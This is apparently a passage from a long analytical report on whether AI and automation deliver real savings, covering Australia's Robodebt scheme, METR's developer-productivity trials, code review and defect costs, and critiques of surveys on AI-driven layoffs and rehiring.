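In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a brief that said the scheme would need new legislation. By March, the Cabinet proposal said that it needed none and that the way the department assessed income would not change. This first warning should have changed the forecast, but the number of planned reviews was still 866,857, and the expected saving had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed officials had dropped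 income averaging.

To legalise averaging, parliament would have had to change the rules for benefits that people had received years earlier, and the Commission expected strong opposition. Without averaging, the scheme would have lost most of its savings. Officials also knew that ministers wanted the scheme, and the Commission described a department in which people were afraid to deliver bad news.

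Human Services could easily limit the effect of later warnings. When a recipient won at the tribunal, the department could correct that person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily use them. In the Masterton case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling on the whole scheme.

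The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, could have stopped the scheme in 2017. Social Services at first gave the Ombudsman only a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When the office asked for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 opinion and falsely said that the scheme had changed since then. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised many practical problems but accepted that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal.

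### Why legality belongs in fitness for purpose

Robodebt divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight, but the law required their actual fortnightly income. Its debts could therefore differ from what people legally owed even when the arithmetic was correct. Averaging was not always unlawful. Staff had sometimes used it before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's earnings were steady.

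A single legal fault can also undo the savings from many cases at once. In the invented office at the start, which could tolerate errors in up to 8 per cent of its automated cases, each mistake added a separate cost. Not every Robodebt debt relied on averaging, but those that did all depended on the same legal assumption. When that assumption failed, the government had to withdraw all of them, even those for the right amount. The 2014 legal advice had identified this risk, which checking a sample of cases for accuracy would not have revealed.

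### The government's defence

Ministers said at the time that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not changed. Human Services said it used averaging only as a last resort, after giving people a chance to supply better information.

The Commission accepted that the department had compared tax and welfare records for years and that some recipients had received too much, but found that the claim of no change was false. Staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, whereas under Robodebt a mismatch was enough to raise a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Calling averaging a last resort did not make it lawful, because a person's failure to reply is not evidence of what they earned.

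The department also rejected claims that a fifth of its letters were wrong. It said about 80 per cent of those sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. But the system created many of those debts by averaging the incomes of people who had not replied, so the figure could not show that the debts were real. After February 2017, when the department required a manual step before averaging, about 48 per cent of people who received a letter had no debt. Other changes may have contributed, but the difference suggests that the 80 per cent figure was a poor measure of accuracy.

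Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used recipients' information in the media to discourage complaints, which the Commission called an abuse of his power. The Commission also found that a later minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly cited accuracy figures that he knew could not be right. Robert said he had a duty to defend the government's programs, but the Commission said this did not oblige ministers to make false statements.

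The Commission found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. It referred him and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which considered the narrower question of whether they had engaged in corrupt conduct.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services until 2017. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

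### Harm that the accounts leave out

The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts. It knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a Robodebt letter, and was confident there had been others. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, could not say how many, and the Commission acknowledged that a reliable figure would be hard to collect.

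Other recipients described anxiety, shame and a lasting distrust of government. Some first learned of a debt from a collection agency. The government could take money from their tax refunds or current benefits, and from 2018 could stop people with Robodebt debts from leaving the country. Staff suffered too, including one who told the Commission that they had heard suicide attempts over the phone and were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

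The A$565 million includes none of this. The Commission said the wider costs to society and the economy were real but did not try to measure them, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

Compensation is a poor substitute for such a measure. At the same press conference, Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, described the A$112 million from the first settlement as interest. More than half of those paid got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The second settlement is meant to compensate people for the harm, but it covers only eligible recipients who registered by May 2026.

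## Software teams: time saved writing code and time spent checking it

Software should be one of the easier places to measure what AI saves, because programmers can run AI-written code and see within minutes whether it passes its tests, whereas Robodebt's recipients often had to prove a computer wrong years later. But in the best-known experiment, AI tools slowed experienced developers down while the developers believed they were working faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, and researchers have struggled to repeat the experiment because many developers now strongly dislike working without them.

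### The 2025 trial

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the experiment with AI tools available between February and June 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The projects were about ten years old on average, had more than a million lines of code and set high standards for contributions. The developers had worked on them for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

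The trial worked as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than about two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. The researchers assigned each task at random to allow or forbid AI.
4. The developer did the work and submitted it, usually for another developer to review, then made any corrections.
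5. The developer reported the time spent before and after the review.

The developers defined the tasks before the random assignment, so nobody could inflate AI's apparent productivity by splitting a task into several afterwards. On tasks that allowed AI, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could choose not to use AI on these tasks.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
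|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the slowdown could have been trivial or much larger. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but the researchers adjusted for this because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder.

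At the measured rate, a task that takes two hours by hand takes about 2 hours 23 minutes with AI. A developer who believes AI cut the time by 20 per cent would assume the same task takes almost three hours by hand, and would therefore think AI had saved 36 minutes when it had added 23.

The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and using it for months barely corrected their mistake.

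### Where the time went

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for answers and reading them. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9 per cent of the time and waiting took another 4 per cent, or about 19 minutes together of that 2-hour-23-minute task. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code.

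Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well, and someone with five years' experience can often fix a bug faster than explain it. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The other three causes were the projects' size, the AI's unreliability and its lack of information about unwritten conventions. Ford also had this last problem with its design tools.

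The 44 per cent of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount to those who had not, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This suggests that lack of practice may not explain the slowdown, but with only 16 developers, comparisons between such small groups are weak evidence either way.

The result applies to early-2025 tools and to experts working on large projects they know well. Becker and colleagues say it is consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. They cite an earlier experiment in which developers wrote a simple web server 56 per cent faster with AI. The better result is unsurprising, because that task is short and standard, with many examples in a model's training data.

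Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. An employer might value that if it keeps good staff from leaving, but it doesn't reduce the hours a task takes. The lower effort may also explain part of the misjudgement, because time could seem to pass faster when the work is easier.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents, which can edit files, run commands and work through a task with little supervision. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The results appeared in February 2026.

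| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a saving, but their intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and thinks the estimates probably understate the true saving, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

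More developers than before refused to join the study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20.

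Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on seven of them and half the time on the other three. This cuts the total from 40 hours to 32.6, a saving of more than 18 per cent. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks to an experiment, the measured saving is 5 per cent.

Unfinished tasks can distort the result in the same direction. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. If other developers abandoned only the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make working by hand look faster than it is.

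Agents also make developers' time harder to record. Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes while the developer does something else. Logging all 40 minutes makes AI look slow, but logging none misses any time the developer lost switching between tasks.

Some problems could make AI look better than it is. Several developers said the quality of their work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they used AI. Others chose different kinds of tasks because AI was good at them. Finishing a low-priority feature in a tenth of the time is worth little if nobody would otherwise have built it.

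*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on a forum, estimates how much the missing tasks and developers might affect the results. It finds speed-ups ranging from 5 to 25 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent overall in METR's data. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour large speed-ups, so the upper figure is more an indication of what is possible than a best guess.

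METR is considering other study designs, such as giving every developer the same fixed tasks or assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

Without a reliable experiment, many companies depend on their developers' own estimates. Anthropic's engineers reported a 50 per cent productivity gain in a late-2025 survey of 132 staff, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. Anthropic makes the tool they were using, but the more general problem is that people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI. The engineers may be right, since their tools were newer than those in the first trial, but the estimate by the developers in that trial was wrong by 39 percentage points.

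### What models can do in late 2026

METR also tests AI models working on their own. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, during the first trial. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

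A model that fails half the time can still save a lot of work. Suppose a developer gives it tasks that would each take 27 hours by hand, reviews every attempt, and redoes the failures. The expected time per task is 13.5 hours plus the review, so the developer saves time if the review takes less than 13.5 hours. This assumes the developer notices every failure, which is harder when the code looks plausible and passes the tests.

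According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks in such tests are much "cleaner" than real work, and agents score substantially lower when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. In the 2025 trial, for example, Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a requested change on their own. But the agents typically left out important documentation and tests, or broke the project's style rules, so somebody still had to finish the work.

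AI models remain weak at work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Developers make similar judgements when they decide what to build or whether a design will still make sense in three years.

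OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents doing the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agents, working without human help, completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users.

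*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these internal results with benchmarks. Naam calculates that, at 80 per cent reliability, benchmark-based estimates for the same models give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times those Google sees. The benchmark estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, so the exact multiples are uncertain. A person might also step in because they changed their mind about what they wanted, which would count against the agent. Even so, a manager who plans staffing around a 27-hour time horizon would probably get less work from the agents than expected.

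Heavy use of agents can also be expensive. Researchers have run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Over 230 working days, that would come to $5.3 million for one person. Few software teams will spend anything like this, but AI no longer costs just a fixed monthly licence fee for each developer. Where the supplier charges by use, every failed attempt adds to the bill.

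### Review, integration and repair

After a developer writes a change, a colleague reviews it. The team then combines it with everyone else's changes, tests the result, releases it and repairs whatever breaks. Writing code faster shortens only the first step, and may lengthen the others if reviewers have more code to read or the code has more faults.

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reviews evidence on how much of the extra code reaches users. The largest study it cites, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Commits, which are saved changes to the code, rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete tools and by 180 per cent with autonomous agents. But with agents, the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

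On those figures, developers made more than twice as many commits for each release as before. Some of the extra work may have been valuable, because each release can contain more improvements than it used to. Developers may also save their work in smaller pieces when they use agents. But a company that took 180 per cent more commits to mean 180 per cent more software would greatly overestimate its output.

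Review time is probably part of the explanation. At Google, a developer spends about 60 minutes of active work getting a change through review, according to a Google study that Bhati cites. That doesn't include the reviewer's time. A developer who sends five changes a week therefore spends about five hours getting them through review. If AI helped the developer send 14, this would take about 14 hours unless the changes became smaller or simpler.

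The table below shows how this could affect an invented team. Only the author's hour in the first column comes from Google's data.

| Hours per change | Without AI | AI halves writing time | Review and repair also grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Author's time in review | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reviewer's time | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Repair after release | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

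Halving the writing time saves this team 31 per cent of its work, but saves nothing if review and repair grow as shown in the last column. Even then, the developer would spend two fewer hours writing the change, which is the most visible part of the job. If AI wrote the code instantly, the team could still save at most 62 per cent unless the other steps also became faster.

Some evidence suggests that the later steps do grow. Google's 2025 DORA study, summarised by Bhati, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery but less stable software. The survey cannot show that AI caused the instability, since companies that adopt AI quickly may also take more risks. In SWE-chat, a Stanford dataset of 6,000 sessions with coding agents, only 44 per cent of the agents' code ended up in users' commits. The agents' code also contained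 more security vulnerabilities than the code people wrote.

The 44 per cent figure overstates the waste if users could reject bad code in seconds. A vulnerability that reviewers miss is more worrying, because it stays in the code.

Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, defines the "oversight burden" as the total effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what AI produces. This is broader than the oversight cost *V* because it includes rework, which belongs in *E*. A team that used Gəruslu's figure as *V* and also counted rework in *E* would count the rework hours twice.

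Gəruslu also describes cognitive overload, the mental strain of sorting through AI suggestions. A request for a moderately complex feature can produce several alternatives, extra options and helper functions that all look reasonable, and the developer has to work out which version fits the rest of the system. Gəruslu recommends asking for small, well-defined pieces of code and limiting the number of attempts the AI gets before a person takes over.

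The evidence for these burdens is thin. Gəruslu relies mainly on eight sources from a search in summer 2025, seven of them blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners, and does not measure how much time the burdens take. Reviewing plausibly falls mostly to senior engineers. If a senior engineer costs twice as much as a junior one, an extra hour of senior review cancels the savings from two fewer hours of junior coding. Senior engineers are also scarce, and changes can pile up quickly once reviewers are near capacity.

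AI can do some of the checking. Meta's TestGen-LLM writes tests and then filters them automatically. In an evaluation on Instagram's code, 75 per cent of its tests built correctly, 57 per cent passed reliably and 25 per cent covered code that existing tests had missed. In later trials, engineers accepted 73 per cent of the tests it recommended, according to Bhati. The team could tolerate a high failure rate because the filter removed most of the bad tests before anyone read them.

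It is less reassuring when an agent checks its own work. If it misunderstands the task, it may make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. In a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues that Bhati describes, agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved, so more tests alone were a poor sign that the code was right.

The savings look most secure where the work is easy to check. Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, describe how Amazon used AI to move about 30,000 applications to a newer version of Java and reported lower effort and costs. Such an upgrade has an unusually clear standard, because each application should do what it did before, while new features rarely have one as clear.

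### Time logs, defects and finished features

In METR's 2025 study, developers wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for tasks of the same forecast length when they could use AI, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer. They therefore produced about 24 per cent more lines per hour. A manager who counted lines would have reported a productivity gain close to the one the developers believed they had made, even though the tasks took longer.

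The share of code that AI writes does not measure savings. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. That share could rise to 90 per cent without saving any time if engineers took as long to review the code as they would have taken to write it.

Time logs are better if the team defines each task in advance and includes the reviewer's hours. METR's trial counted the developer's time, including corrections after review, but not the reviewer's. A team could randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, as METR did, but it would need many. With 246 tasks, METR's confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide. Halving that width would take roughly four times as many tasks, or about 1,000. Ten developers who each finish five tasks a week would need 20 weeks, and by then they would probably be using a better model. Smaller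 trials can still detect a very large saving or loss.

Teams need to track defects over a longer period, because some appear months after release. Mandl and Mandl recommend tracking defect density, usually the number of defects per thousand lines of code, along with lead time (how long a change takes to reach users) and maintainability. Density can mislead when AI writes longer code. Suppose a feature used to take 1,000 lines and contain five defects, and now takes 1,470 lines and contains six. Density has fallen from 5 to about 4.1 defects per thousand lines, but the team has one more defect to fix. Counting defects per finished feature avoids this problem.

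A finished feature is also closer to what the company is paying for. Bhati proposes counting a change only after it has passed review, testing, security checks and deployment. In three randomised field experiments that Bhati cites, covering 4,867 developers, AI raised the number of completed tasks by about 26 per cent. That is good evidence of higher output, although developers can appear to complete more by splitting work into smaller tasks. A team can limit this by agreeing on the features before work begins and checking later whether anyone uses them.

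Even if developers really do produce more features, the company saves money only if it then needs fewer developers or contractors, or can avoid hires it would otherwise have made. If it builds more instead, the return depends on how much the extra features earn.

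## How common lost savings are: surveys and field studies

The cases so far drew attention because something went wrong or because a company advertised its savings. They show how savings can shrink, but not how often.

The most quoted figures on how often savings are lost come from surveys by companies that sell services to employers. Workday's *Beyond Productivity* covers time spent correcting AI output. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) and Orgvue's *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2025) cover organisations that cut jobs. The staffing firm Robert Half asked hiring managers whether they had refilled such jobs, and SHL, which sells staff assessment tests, asked workers whether an employer had wanted them back.

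| Sponsor and what it sells | Who answered | When | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday: HR and finance software | 3,200 people who use AI at work, in companies with revenue of at least $100 million | November 2025 | Weekly hours AI saved them, and hours they spent fixing poor AI output from others |
| Careerminds: support for laid-off staff | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | February 2026 | How many roles they refilled, and whether this cost more than the cuts had saved |
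| Orgvue: workforce-planning software | 1,163 senior leaders at large organisations | February to March 2025 | Whether they had made staff redundant because of AI, and whether they had made wrong decisions about it |
| Robert Half: staffing | US hiring managers; 1,365 in Canada | US results published July 2026 | Whether they had brought back the same or similar roles after cutting them because of AI |
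| SHL: staff assessment | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | June to July 2026 | Whether AI had replaced them and the same employer had later asked them back |

The sponsors' summaries give answers but not the full questionnaires, so the last column is based on how the results are worded. All five sponsors would gain if employers decided they needed more help with staffing or AI. This may influence which numbers they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

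### Hours saved and hours spent fixing

Workday's best-known result is that rework uses up about 37 per cent of the time AI saves, so a person who saves ten hours keeps a little over six. Workday did not ask about set-up and other costs.

The 37 per cent figure compares respondents' estimates of how much time AI saved on their own tasks with their estimates of how long they spent "clarifying, correcting, or rewriting low-quality AI outputs received from others". The second estimate leaves out time they spent fixing AI's answers to their own requests, although some respondents may have subtracted this from the first.

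Colleagues also sent each other poor drafts before AI existed. If an employee used to spend an hour a week correcting reports and now spends an hour and a half correcting AI-written ones, AI has added half an hour of work, but Workday's method would count all 90 minutes.

People are also bad at estimating time saved, as METR's 2025 trial with software developers showed. If Workday's respondents thought they had saved ten hours but had actually saved seven, the 3.7 hours of rework would cancel 53 per cent of the saving rather than 37 per cent.

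Workday also reports that only 14 per cent of employees "consistently achieve net-positive outcomes" from AI. It sorted people into four groups, according to whether they saved a lot of time or a little and whether they spent a lot of time fixing output or a little. The 14 per cent are apparently those who save a lot and fix little. The other 86 per cent can therefore include people who gain time overall, such as someone who saves one hour a week and fixes nothing, or someone who saves seven hours and spends three on repairs.

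Workday first writes that 77 per cent of its most overburdened users check AI output more rigorously than human work, but later in the same report it writes that 77 per cent check it at least as rigorously. The difference matters because checking AI output as carefully as a colleague's work adds no checking beyond what human work already gets.

Robert Half surveyed 1,005 Canadian workers and found that when they use generative AI on a task, they spend a third of their working time on it checking and refining the result, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. This is a third of the time the task takes with AI, not of the time saved. If a three-hour task now takes 90 minutes, including 30 minutes of checking, the worker has still saved half the time.

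### How many employers refilled jobs

More than three in four of Careerminds' respondents said their organisation had laid people off because of technology such as AI. Of those organisations, 68.3 per cent had refilled at least a quarter of the roles, including 35.6 per cent that had refilled more than half.

Among the organisations Careerminds asked, 30.9 per cent spent more on bringing roles back than they had saved by cutting them, 42.37 per cent broke even, and 26.69 per cent came out ahead. The report presents these results under a heading that 75 per cent of organisations "found AI redundancies cost more than they saved", but its data support only 31 per cent, or 73 per cent if those that broke even are included.

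The three percentages match 146, 200 and 126 answers out of 472, so the question probably went only to people whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI. The large break-even group is a little suspicious, because wages saved and rehiring costs are seldom equal. An HR manager knows who left and who came back but may never see the software bill, so many of the 200 probably had no figures and picked the middle answer.

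It is also unclear whether respondents counted all the cuts or only those they reversed. Suppose a company cuts ten jobs that cost $60,000 a year each, then refills four of them after six months. On each of those four, it saved $30,000 in wages but spent $35,000 on hiring, so it lost $20,000 in total. The six jobs it left empty save $360,000 a year, before severance pay and the cost of the AI. An HR manager at this company could truthfully say that bringing roles back had cost more than it saved, even if the cuts as a whole saved money.

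In response to a separate question, about 21 per cent said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, 66 per cent said it had successfully replaced some of them, and 12 per cent said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved.

Robert Half's figure is much lower. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) reports that 32 per cent of US hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI later had to bring back the same or similar roles. The Canadian figure was 34 per cent. According to TechSpot, an earlier Robert Half report put the share at about 29 per cent, with finance highest at 44 per cent.

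These percentages apply only to employers that had cut jobs because of AI, but reports tend to omit this condition. Robert Half's *Navigating the AI era* correctly gives the figure as 3 in 10 of those who eliminated positions, while the company's *The AI hiring paradox* gives it as 3 in 10 employers. If a fifth of employers had cut jobs because of AI, 3 in 10 of them would be only 6 per cent of all employers.

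### Rehiring because business grew

An employer may refill a job because business has grown, which doesn't mean the saving was lost. Among the US managers who brought roles back, 39 per cent gave higher business demand as a reason, while 40 per cent said the work needed knowledge AI couldn't replace and 38 per cent said it needed more oversight than expected. In an April 2026 survey of more than 2,000 US hiring managers, 66 per cent planned to increase permanent hiring in the second half of the year, according to Robert Half's *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring in second half* (2026).

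Suppose a support team has 100 people, and AI allows 90 to do the same work, so the company cuts ten jobs. Demand then grows by 10 per cent, so the team needs 99 people and the company hires nine. A survey would show that the company refilled nine of the ten jobs. But without AI, the team would now need 110 people, so the saving has grown from ten jobs to eleven.

A company that refills none of the jobs it cut may still have lost its savings to errors, or may be giving customers worse service.

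### Workers who say their employer asked them back

SHL's results attracted wide coverage in October 2026. In the US, 19 per cent of respondents said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. The UK figure was 13 per cent, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). The headline on Hong's article, "Nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI are being asked back", misstates the US result, because the 19 per cent is a share of all the employed Americans SHL surveyed, most of whom had not been replaced by AI.

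The result is hard to take at face value. About 160 million Americans have jobs, and 19 per cent of them is 30 million. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts announced US job cuts and the reasons employers give, attributed 184,538 cuts to AI between 2023 and July 2026 in its *Challenger Report*. Its figures through October bring the total to about 193,000. The count misses cuts that employers didn't announce or didn't attribute to AI, but it is unlikely to be too low by a factor of 150. Some of SHL's respondents may have meant that AI took over part of their job for a while, and people who answer online surveys for a reward sometimes click yes without reading carefully.

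SHL counted invitations to return, not people who went back. Of the roughly 330 people who said AI had replaced them, 51 per cent would want a substantial pay rise to return and only 8 per cent would refuse outright. If employers agreed, these rises would add to the cost of reversal in *F* and to wages every year after that. But survey answers about what people would ask for are weak evidence of what they would get.

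### Where the 55 per cent comes from

In early 2025, the research firm Vitreous World surveyed business leaders for Orgvue. *Falling expectation among business leaders that AI will replace people* (Alsop, 2025) reports that 39 per cent of them had made employees redundant because of AI, and that 55 per cent of those leaders admitted to "wrong decisions about those redundancies". That is about 250 people, or 21 per cent of the leaders surveyed. Articles often report the 55 per cent figure as the share of companies that regret AI layoffs.

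The headline on Orgvue's announcement attributed the 55 per cent to "businesses", without mentioning that the question covered only those that had made AI redundancies. Canadian HR Reporter changed the meaning by writing that 55 per cent called the redundancies the wrong decision. Leaders can make wrong decisions about redundancies without regretting them all. One who cut 200 jobs may think ten of the choices were mistaken and still be pleased with the other 190.

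Orgvue's follow-up, published in March 2026, found that 32 per cent of organisations that had reduced headcount because of AI's promised savings had since had to rehire, according to TechIntelPro's *Orgvue Research* (2026). This agrees with Robert Half but not with Careerminds, whose 68 per cent is more than twice as high even though it excludes organisations that refilled less than a quarter of the roles. One possible reason is that Careerminds surveyed only HR staff whose organisations had recently made layoffs.

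Fair Play Talks reported that in the same Orgvue study, 43 per cent of organisations gave economic conditions as the main reason for layoffs and 31 per cent gave restructuring. S&P Global concluded that other factors were often at least as important as AI in recent job cuts. If a company really cut jobs because sales were falling, and rehired when sales recovered, its rehiring is not evidence about AI. Some companies did cut jobs in the hope of future savings, though. Nita Chhinzer, who studies management at the University of Guelph, said in Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) that these were among the first layoffs she had seen where "the financial savings hadn't happened yet".

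### Gartner's forecasts

The research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would hire people for similar work under different job titles. This prediction is commonly repeated as a claim that half of companies that cut staff for AI are already rehiring them. In a survey result from the same press release that has received less attention, only 20 per cent of the 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced their number of agents because of AI.

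Tilo (2026), in *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*, reported Gartner's September 2026 forecast that 30 per cent of employees laid off because of AI would need to be rehired by 2029, often at a higher cost. The earlier forecast of 50 per cent was a share of companies, not employees, so both forecasts could be right. For example, if ten companies each lay off 100 people and five of them rehire 60 each, half of the companies have rehired and 30 per cent of the employees have returned.

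In *Over 50% of Customer Service Organizations Will Double Their Technology Spend* (2026), Gartner also expects more than half of customer service organisations to double their technology spending by 2028 without an equivalent cut in staff. That would raise *A* in the identity without lowering the wage bill by as much. None of these forecasts is a measurement, and Gartner sells advice on avoiding such outcomes.

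### How IBM became a reversal

A hiring plan can end up on a list of failures, as IBM's did. The company's AI assistant for employees' HR questions resolved about 94 per cent of routine requests. In early 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the US. Kelly Services (2026), a staffing firm, put these facts side by side in a list of AI reversals that also includes Ford and Commonwealth Bank, writing that the assistant "stumbled on the remaining 6%". *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) likewise groups IBM's hiring with Ford's return to veteran engineers.

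Neither fact shows that IBM lost its saving. The hiring plan covers jobs across the company, including software development, and IBM did not present it as a way to rebuild the HR department. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had said in 2025 that AI had replaced the work of a few hundred HR staff and that total employment had risen because IBM was hiring more programmers and salespeople. By his account, the company moved the money to other work.

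The other 6 per cent of requests are passed to staff, as some will be with any such system. Suppose an HR department receives 100,000 requests a year that used to cost $6 each, or $600,000 in total. If the 6,000 that staff still handle cost $30 each because they are difficult, they come to $180,000. The remaining $420,000 would have to cover the software, checking and errors, and it might well do so. IBM has not published enough to calculate the result, so its HR assistant cannot be counted as a proven saving or as a reversal.

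### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally and colleagues at MIT's NANDA project, is the source of the claim that 95 per cent of generative AI pilots produce no measurable return. In the first half of 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences. The projects therefore used models that are now well out of date.

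The 5 per cent that succeeded were custom or task-specific tools that users or executives said had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The researchers relied on interviews, not company accounts, and described their figures as directionally accurate.

Critics objected to the small, self-selected sample and to the headline success rate of 5 per cent, which counted organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. In the report, 60 per cent of organisations had looked into such tools, 20 per cent had reached a pilot and 5 per cent had put one into use successfully. A quarter of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, which is still a low rate. General chatbots such as ChatGPT did better, with about 40 per cent of organisations reporting that they had deployed them.

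A project can also save money without visibly affecting profit. A company with annual costs of $500 million that saves $200,000 on invoice processing cuts its costs by 0.04 per cent, which ordinary changes in sales would hide. The same report describes companies that saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts with outside suppliers, which are cashable savings like Klarna's. The NANDA project develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommends agents that learn and remember as the remedy, so the project's researchers had an interest in showing that existing tools fell short.

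### Studies that measured the work

Researchers with access to company or government records can avoid many of these problems. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. The assistant suggested replies during a chat, and the agent decided whether to use them.

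Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30 per cent, and the quality of their work improved. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents who had used the assistant stayed faster when it was temporarily unavailable, which suggests they had learned from it.

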